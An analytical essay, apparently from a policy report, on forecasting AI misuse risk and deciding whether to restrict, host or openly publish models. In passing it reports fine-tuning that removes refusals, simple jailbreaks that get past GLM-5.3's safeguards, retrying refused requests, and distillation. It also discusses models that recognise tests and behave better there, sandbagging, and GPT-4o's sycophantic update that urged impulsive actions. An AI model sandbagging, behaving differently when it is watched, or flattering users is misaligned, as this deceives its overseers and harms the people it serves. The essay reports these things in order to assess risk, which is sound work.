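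Trials by developers are often much smaller. Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and counted the mistakes that would have ruined it. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 out of a possible 18, and the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. An earlier group of 10 averaged 5.6 with Opus 4.5, which would make the newer Opus 4.6 less helpful. But the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which could explain the difference, and so could chance, with groups this small.

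The baseline matters as much as the size of the groups. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. This reasonably tracks how much AI has added in total, but it overstates the risk a new release adds if people can already use something nearly as good.

### Expert red-teaming

Uplift trials take months, so developers also ask specialists to explore what a model can do. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview on every stage of developing a weapon and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. For CB-2, it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts.

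In red-teaming, specialists can find dangers that no fixed exam includes, and they can follow up on a suspicious answer. Several concluded that Mythos Preview helps users most in the subjects they know least about. One warned that this impression could be partly an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. Red-teaming also has no comparison group. As Gupta and colleagues argue, it can prove that a dangerous ability exists, but on its own it cannot show how much the model would help a typical novice.

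The same difficulty arises with safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with its outer filters off, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later tested the filters too, using a set of prompts on which the best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests. A 90% refusal rate may stop fewer than 90% of attackers, because they can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). However, the provider may notice the attempts and close the account, which the refusal rate does not reflect either.

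### Bayesian networks

Cybercrime is common enough that forecasters can try to quantify every step in an attack. Jackson and colleagues recommend doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. For example, the chance that an attacker breaks into a company might depend on the AI model's score in a hacking test, and the chance that the attacker steals data depends on whether the break-in succeeds. When a better model appears, the forecaster enters its score and recalculates everything that depends on it.

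*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine of these networks, for threats ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. The attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the one before. Modest help at each step can therefore more than double the chance that an attack succeeds. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance, succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time.

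Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one network, which covered ransomware attacks against small businesses. Each gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed the reasons with the others and then revised the figures. A computer repeatedly drew values from the revised ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than for the chances of success.

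Because expert time is expensive, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts for the other eight networks. On the ransomware network, where they could compare the model with human experts, its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'. In seven of the nine networks, expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. They were lower in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave much narrower ranges than those in the baseline data.

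Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The data are poor, since criminals rarely publicise failed attacks and companies often keep quiet about successful ones. Known cases help only a little. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, but one case does not show how many others will try. The networks also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, so a developer would have to account for its safeguards separately. The networks are more useful for locating disagreements. Two experts whose estimates of total losses differ tenfold can use them to find out whether they disagree about the number of criminals or the strength of corporate defences.

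### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A model in wide use can also do harm through a fault so rare that testers never see it. If a model fails with probability p on each use, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n tests without a failure, a forecaster can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

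After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record in OpenAI's test of staying within its limits, but if that test had 300 cases (a hypothetical number), Astra could still overstep in 1% of similar situations.

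A language model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. An ordinary test records only a pass or a fail, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request. If a million people each send a request with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will get such an answer.

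The riskiest of 1,000 requests will usually be riskier than the riskiest of 100. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the probability that the riskiest of n requests produces a harmful response, then −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to many more requests.

The tests mainly used Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk in 90,000 requests, made from only 900, came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest request came that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

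An error of a factor of ten could mean ten failures a year instead of one, but even a forecast this rough is informative when the test produced no failures. The method has two larger limits. The researchers forecast failures for at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they tested, while popular services answer billions of requests a day. They also assumed that future users would send the same kinds of request as the testers, but attackers change their approach when a model refuses.

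### Models that recognise tests

Both the 3/n rule and this kind of extrapolation require the tests to be a fair sample of real use. The tests are not a fair sample if a model recognises some of them and behaves better in those than it otherwise would. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests, but recognises 900 of them and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the other 100 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3%, not 0.3%. The forecaster usually does not know how many tests the model recognised, and if it recognised all of them, the results set no upper limit.

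Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises testers to check for this because it could lead them to underestimate a model. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for sandbagging and also searched the model's internal activity for signs that it had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. Such checks can reveal a problem, but finding nothing does not prove that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

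### How much rests on judgement

In April 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview, a model it had decided to offer only to selected partners. It acknowledged that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", meaning that it scores too high for those tests to show the limits of its abilities. The company had to rely more on trends in performance, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and on staff members' impressions, which it called "inherently subjective".

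Anthropic had used a set of AI research tasks to rule out that a model could greatly speed up AI development, since a model that failed them could hardly do so. Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on all of them. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the tasks to rule out that the model could replace its researchers, although the results did not show that it could. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also disclosed that, late in the process, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

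Experienced staff may notice weaknesses that no benchmark measures, so relying more on judgement does not necessarily make a forecast worse. But it makes the forecast harder for outsiders to check, especially when the company states its conclusion in words without a probability. Anthropic, for example, described the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of catastrophic risk for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

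## Which kinds of release can be undone?

Undoing a release can mean stopping further use of the model or reversing the effects of its use so far. A developer can usually stop further use if it controls every copy of the weights. Nobody can fully reverse the effects, because people keep what they got from the model after they lose access to it.

### Internal use and partner access

A company that uses a model only internally can switch it off quickly and can usually list everyone who had access. But code that the model wrote stays in the company's products, and staff remember what they learned from it. If the model acted outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, switching it off does not repair the other company's systems. If a thief copies the weights, the developer cannot recall them, much as if it had published them openly.

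A developer can end partner access by closing a few accounts, but the partners keep their findings. Anthropic gave selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that these teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If Anthropic had then closed the programme, the partners would still have known about those flaws. Honest partners use that knowledge to repair the flaws, which is the purpose of the programme, and the repairs remain after access ends. A dishonest partner could use the same knowledge for attacks, so the developer has to vet partners before granting access.

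### Hosted access

A company can replace a hosted model within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. Free users had it by the next morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

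OpenAI took three days to decide on the rollback and about a day to complete it. The rollback could not reverse an impulsive decision someone had made with the model's encouragement.

OpenAI found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. Users had complained about the April update and welcomed its removal after a few days, but by August they had been using GPT-4o for more than a year.

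Businesses also come to depend on a model when they build products around it and test those products against its behaviour. Withdrawing the model therefore tends to cause more disruption the longer it has been available. A developer that releases a model counting on being able to withdraw it later should expect that decision to become harder, even though the technical step stays just as easy.

### Partial withdrawal

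Full shutdown is rarely the only choice. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, proposed that developers prepare in advance for dangers that emerge only after release, with plans for monitoring, for acting on what they find and for recovering afterwards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the main tools, which a developer can combine:

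| Tool | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Misuse by people the developer has identified or has not approved | Attackers who open new accounts or borrow approved ones |
| Limiting how often people use the model | Attacks that need thousands of requests | Harm from a single answer |
| Removing a capability or feature, such as web browsing | Tasks that depend on it | Tasks that users can finish with their own tools |
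| Blocking a type of use | Open requests for that use | Requests that disguise their purpose |
| Shutting the model down | All further hosted use | Everything users have already obtained |

To restrict a model only partially, a developer must be able to tell some users or requests from others. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for all its customers because it could not verify their nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company that already had this information could have kept serving some customers.

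Developers also need to keep continuous logs and decide beforehand what evidence would trigger each measure. Even a prepared company may hesitate to act. O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the disincentives. If one developer restricts its model and its competitors do not, both customers and attackers can switch to a competitor.

### What users keep from a hosted model

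A rival can collect a hosted model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) says that in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude, which used large numbers of API requests to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic responded with measures that included preventing users from editing conversation history. These measures make further collection harder, but they cannot remove answers that a rival has already stored.

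It is unclear how much ability passes to the rival this way. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied a day later, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently so, and gave the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 as an example. A rival model's strength may not come from distillation, since its developer will have added training of its own. But if distillation helps at all, offering hosted access may shorten the time until someone publishes an open model with similar abilities.

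Knowledge of software flaws also outlasts access to the model that found them, and it can spread even when defenders handle it properly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. An attacker can study a fix to find the flaw, then attack people who do not have the fix yet. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 develop attacks this way for six recent Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. In the attack they describe, loading a web page is enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords.

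A defender might use a closed model to find a flaw and report it responsibly, and an attacker might then use an open model to exploit the flaw that the published fix reveals. Withdrawing the closed model at that point would not help, but Mozilla, for example, could reduce the danger by getting updates to users faster. Similarly, a developer can close the account of someone who has published a new jailbreak, but everyone who read the description can still try it.

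### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer cannot shut off a model once its weights are public, because downloaded copies stay with whoever has them. The developer can publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer can publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but it cannot take back any version it has published.

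Safeguards built into the weights are usually easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained one of the company's open models further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on a test of general science.

Attackers may not need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. They work for a competitor, but they also acknowledged that the model's abilities could help defenders. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, helped write the framework that describes open releases as one-directional, so the company understood that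 it could not add stronger safeguards to downloaded copies later.

### OpenAI's test of harmful retraining

A developer that cannot correct an open release has to predict what hostile users could turn it into. OpenAI tried to do this before it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. Other developers had reported how often the published version of a model refused harmful requests, which is little evidence of what an altered version would do.

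The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that succeed. After removing its refusals, they taught it to search the web during biology tasks and trained it on specialist questions. They also used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into laboratory procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find them. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

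The retrained model scored substantially higher on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

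The cyberattack training made little difference. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. In simulated computer networks, every model tested scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI based its decision to release both models on two questions, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether attackers could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, even with OpenAI's own training tools. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI thought the marginal risk was small.

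This was a much better test than counting refusals, because the researchers measured the model that an attacker would use. In some respects it assumed a stronger attacker than is likely, since few outsiders have OpenAI's training tools. The researchers also did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was. But the danger could also have looked smaller than it was, because the researchers used fairly simple tools and small datasets and did not restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training.

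OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some other biology material in gpt-oss's training data. This seems to have given little protection, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, judging by a comparison with o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. A company hosting the model could detect or limit that many attempts. Someone with a downloaded copy can make them in private, for example when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of attempts against a live system would be easy to notice.

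An open model's weights remain available after better retraining methods appear, so a forecast of its danger has no natural end date. In practice, the forecast matters less once better models are released. On an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, and Kimi K2.6, an open model published eight months later, scores about 152. An attacker would now have little reason to choose gpt-oss-120b, so its marginal risk has shrunk even though nobody can recall the weights.

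Comparing each new model only with existing open models can also mislead. Suppose each of ten successive open models is 10% better at some dangerous task than the one before. Every developer can truthfully call its addition small, but the last model is about 2.6 times as capable at that task as the starting point (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider the absolute danger as well as the marginal risk.

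### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting a closed model can keep an ability from the public only until someone publishes weights that have it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding, for each open model, the first publicly available closed model that had matched its score on a combined index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

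Open-weight models' average lag over several releases is a more reliable measure than their lag on a single day. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability at four months for January to May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025.

For cyberattack, the ability that prompted several recent restrictions, most estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. AISI found in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports more recent tests on three simulated networks, where Kimi performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Kimi's weights were released in November, so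 the lag was about five months.

The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore that open models lag by three to four months in general ability and four to seven in cyberattack, but neither range is firm. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 lagged more overall than on cyberattack, by six months compared with four. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to the real lag.

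All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available, but Raschka notes that its developer may have had the ability for months by then. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in September, the published lag is five months and the real lag is eight. Withholding the closed model might lengthen the lag, because rivals could not train on its answers, but it will not stop them from developing the same ability on their own.

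Uren (2026) argued in June, two months after Anthropic held Mythos back, that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about it moot. AISI regards the time before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Uren would be right if defenders could do little in a few months, but the Glasswing partners found thousands of flaws in that time. A restriction that delays an ability by five months can be worthwhile if people use the time, but it achieves much less if they assume the ability will stay out of reach.

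### What restrictions on open weights would cost

The permanence of an open release is also one of its benefits. A hospital or small business with its own copy of a model need not worry that the provider will change or retire it, as happened with GPT-4o. AISI notes that users can also keep their data private. Researchers can repeat their experiments on an open model, which they cannot do with a closed model after its company retires it.

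Open models also put downward pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cheaper attacks are a danger, but at those prices a charity or a volunteer software project can also afford to check its own systems. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal.

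A government could lift a ban on open weights after a few years, but the ban's effects would be hard to reverse. By then, developers would have disbanded their open-model teams, users would have moved to hosted services, and a few companies might have become too dominant for new competitors to displace. Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, makes a similar argument from the history of web browsers.

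That is a strong argument against a general ban but a weaker one against delaying a particular model. The cassava model fits on a phone, so a rule that covered only the most capable systems would not affect it. A delay would mostly hurt defenders and competitors who need frontier abilities. But because a developer can end a delay at any time and cannot undo a publication, waiting has some value if useful evidence is likely to arrive in the meantime. If developers delay every new model on the same grounds, though, they never release open weights at the frontier, which has the same effect as a ban.

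### US policy since 2024

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, compared three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and actively promoting them. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended monitoring. Part of the problem, the agency found, was that even with perfect predictions of what models could do, it would be "extremely difficult" to quantify the risks and benefits that open release would add, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

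That conclusion was reasonable in 2024, but the evidence has changed. Governments and researchers can now measure the lag, and they have open models that build working attacks.

Federal policy has nevertheless stayed permissive. After an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House drew up a voluntary scheme to test advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release. People familiar with the plan said in early August that it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported on 20 August that the White House had also left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". By mid-October the government had not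 put Chinese open-model companies on its trade blacklist, although Zhou describes procurement bans and other narrower measures against their models.

The exemption has a rationale, since the most capable models are closed and the government would be testing each new ability where it first appears. But the scheme therefore covers only releases that a developer can withdraw. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an exempt open model could still face review later if its abilities advanced suddenly. If the developer had already published the weights, officials could use the results to warn defenders, but they could not get the copies back.

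## How likely must the harm be before a restriction is justified?

A restriction has drawbacks even if the model would have done no harm, so it is worth imposing only if the harm is likely enough. The decision threshold is the probability of harm above which restricting a model is better than releasing it.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability of harm if the developer releases the model, L the loss if the harm occurs, a the share of that expected loss which the restriction averts, and C the benefit that people forgo under the restriction. Restricting costs C for certain and averts an expected loss of p × a × L. It is the better choice when p × a × L is greater than C, which means when

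p > C / (aL).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would bring benefits of $20 million, that the harm would cost $1 billion, and that the restriction would avert all of it. In millions of dollars, C = 20, L = 1,000 and a = 1, so the threshold is 2%. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 3% should restrict the model, even though it would do no harm in 97 cases out of 100. The civil courts' standard of "more likely than not" would be the right threshold only if the loss were twice the benefit.

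Developers can usually choose among several restrictions with different costs and effects. Suppose that filters would cost $2 million and avert 60% of the expected loss from a $1 billion harm. They are justified once the probability of harm passes 2/(0.6 × 1,000), or about 0.3%. Full withdrawal costs $20 million, which is $18 million more than filters, and averts the other 40% as well, so it beats filters only above 18/(0.4 × 1,000), or 4.5%. If filters were unavailable, withdrawal would be justified above 2%. A cheap safeguard therefore raises the probability needed to justify a withdrawal. Not all safeguards are cheap, though. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin reported in August 2026.

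A company's threshold for restricting a model can be much higher than society's. If the developer in the example would collect half of the benefit and bear a tenth of the loss, it weighs a $10 million gain against a possible $100 million loss and restricts the model only if the probability of harm is above 10%. When that probability is between 2% and 10%, release has a positive expected value for the company but a negative one for society.

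### When other models offer the same help

The share a depends on what attackers could use instead. In the earlier hospital example, restricting the model lowered the probability of a serious attack from 10% to 7%, so a = 0.3 and the threshold rises to 20/(0.3 × 1,000), or 6.7%. A forecast of 10% therefore still justifies restricting the model. But if a rival's model offers nearly the same help, and restricting this one lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.5%, then a = 0.05 and the threshold is 40%. If a is below 0.02, the threshold exceeds 100%, so no forecast could justify the restriction.

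Developers who make this argument often leave out that customers, like attackers, may be able to switch to the rival's model, and would then lose less from the restriction. If the rival's model gives customers 95% of the benefit, C falls from $20 million to $1 million and the threshold returns to 2%. A substitute favours release only when attackers can replace the model more easily than customers can. That may be true of open models, since an attacker needs only one that works, while a company may have legal or security reasons to avoid them.

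Developers who follow this argument can also create a risk that none of them would choose. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and either model would give attackers all the help they need. Each company is right that withholding its model would avert nothing if the other released. If both reason this way, both release. A government with power over both companies could avert the whole loss, so it should use a = 1 where each company uses a value near zero.

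Anthropic has given marginal risk a growing role in its policy. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, the same capability threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. If the company now relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report explaining the decision.

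GovAI's analysts preferred this openness to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They argued that the older clause would have given the company an incentive to describe its marginal risk as small even when it was not. Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in OpenAI's framework, and noted that Meta promised to stop development only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. They warned that such provisions tie a company's standards to what its competitors do.

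A fixed baseline avoids that problem. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes baselines fixed at a point in time from marginal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. A company cannot lower the risk measured this way by citing what a rival recently published. But this measure, like Anthropic's 2023 baseline for biology, cannot show how much danger one company would prevent by withholding one model.

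### The value of waiting

The formula so far treats the decision as final. But a developer may be able to wait for evidence, or release a model and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Suppose that $5 million of the $20 million in benefits comes in a first period and $15 million in a second, and that the probability of harm is 1%. A developer using the simple threshold of 2% would release the model at once. The table compares that choice with three others, in millions of dollars.

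| Choice | Value if the model is safe (99%) | Value if it is dangerous (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release irrevocably now | 20 | 20 − 1,000 = −980 | 10 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 15 | 0 | 14.85 |
| Release with hosted access now, withdraw after a tenth of the loss | 20 | 5 − 100 = −95 | 18.85 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then release irrevocably | 15 | 15 − 1,000 = −985 | 5 |

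Waiting to learn whether the system is dangerous is worth $4.85 million more than an irrevocable release, even though the forecast is only half the simple threshold. The developer gives up $5 million of early benefits but avoids a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Hosted release does even better, because users get the early benefits and the developer can prevent most of the loss. Waiting without learning anything is the worst of the four options, since it gives up the early benefits and leaves the danger unchanged.

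The same figures give different thresholds for different kinds of release. Publishing weights, which is irrevocable, is worth 20 − 1,000p and waiting for the truth is worth 15 − 15p, so waiting is better once p exceeds about 0.5%. Hosted release is worth 20 − 115p, so waiting is better only once p exceeds 5%. A developer should therefore require p to be about ten times lower before publishing weights than before offering hosted access. The gap would be smaller if open weights brought larger benefits than hosted access.

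These results depend on how much the developer learns and how fast it can act. If waiting reveals the truth with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing, it is worth 5 + 9.85q, which exceeds the 10 from irrevocable release only if q is above 51%. Hosted release beats waiting as long as the developer withdraws the model before half the loss has occurred. That is plausible for a wave of fraud that builds over months, but much less so for a pathogen, because the developer might learn of the misuse only after the pathogen had begun to spread.

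The reasoning comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. Development is hard to reverse if people later come to value the area more. They showed that even a planner who is not risk-averse should count the lost chance to use later information against development. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, the French economist Claude Henry similarly showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". In the example, a developer that waits gains $9.85 million from being able to act on what it learns, the difference between $14.85 million and $5 million.

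### Economic models of AI release

Economists who have applied this idea to AI disagree about whether uncertainty favours delay, mainly because they make different assumptions about where information comes from. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risk of a disaster as time passes, whether or not it uses the technology more. They also assume that a disaster would leave some industries unable to go back to older methods. Under those conditions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up if no disaster occurs. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption.

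*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. Faster adoption then reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. The two results match different rows of the table. Waiting is worth 14.85 if information arrives with time, but only 5 if it arrives only through use.

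Each assumption fits some questions about AI better than others. A developer can learn from further testing whether a model can break into a corporate network, but little about how many people will try to use it that way, because that depends on attackers who don't have the model yet. Delay is most valuable when the main uncertainty is about what the model can do. If it is about what people will do with the model, limited release is more informative.

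*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies limited release. In its model, each user benefits from an AI product but also imposes a harm of unknown size on every household. The developer can first offer the product to a sample of users, and a larger sample is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator and bears only a small part of the harm.

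If the product does not harm its users, immediate full release is best for society when u ≥ (N + χ)σ². Here u is the benefit to one user, N is the number of households, σ² is the expected harm that one user does to each household, and χ is the developer's exposure to that harm relative to a household's. If u is $10, there are a million households and χ = 1, full release is best only when one user's expected harm to each household is below about a thousandth of a cent. The developer, which counts only the harm to itself, would release the product to everyone even if that harm were close to $10.

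Above society's limit, the best policy is a trial. The trial should be larger when the information would be more valuable, and smaller when each test user is expected to do more harm. After the trial, the regulator either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

Regulators could instead let developers release what they like and pay for any harm afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if developers and regulators agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. A regulator could correct for this with a tax charged in advance, but only if it knew what the developer really believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower the tax. If the regulator requires trials and then decides whether to approve the release, it doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs.

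The model is a good reason for staged release, but it makes trials look more informative than they may be. In it, harm is proportional to the number of users, as with misinformation or damage to people's judgement. Catastrophic misuse may come from one person in a million, and a trial with 10,000 ordinary users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of the kind of trial they describe, but Anthropic chose its partners because they were defenders, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what attackers would do.

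Guerreiro and colleagues also consider releases that nobody can reverse. The best policy is then a single now-or-never test that allows the release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and forbids it otherwise. This version leaves out any learning before the decision, but a developer of open weights can first offer the model through hosted access for a few months and publish the weights only if that goes well.

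### Disputed values

People disagree about C and L at least as much as about p. If plausible values of C run from $10 million to $40 million and plausible values of L from $200 million to $5 billion, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. People could then disagree about whether a 1% forecast justifies a restriction, though they would all agree about a forecast of 0.01% or 50%. Writing out the formula at least shows where they disagree. Two people who accept the 1% forecast may disagree because one values the model's benefits to medicine more highly, and further testing of the model won't resolve that.

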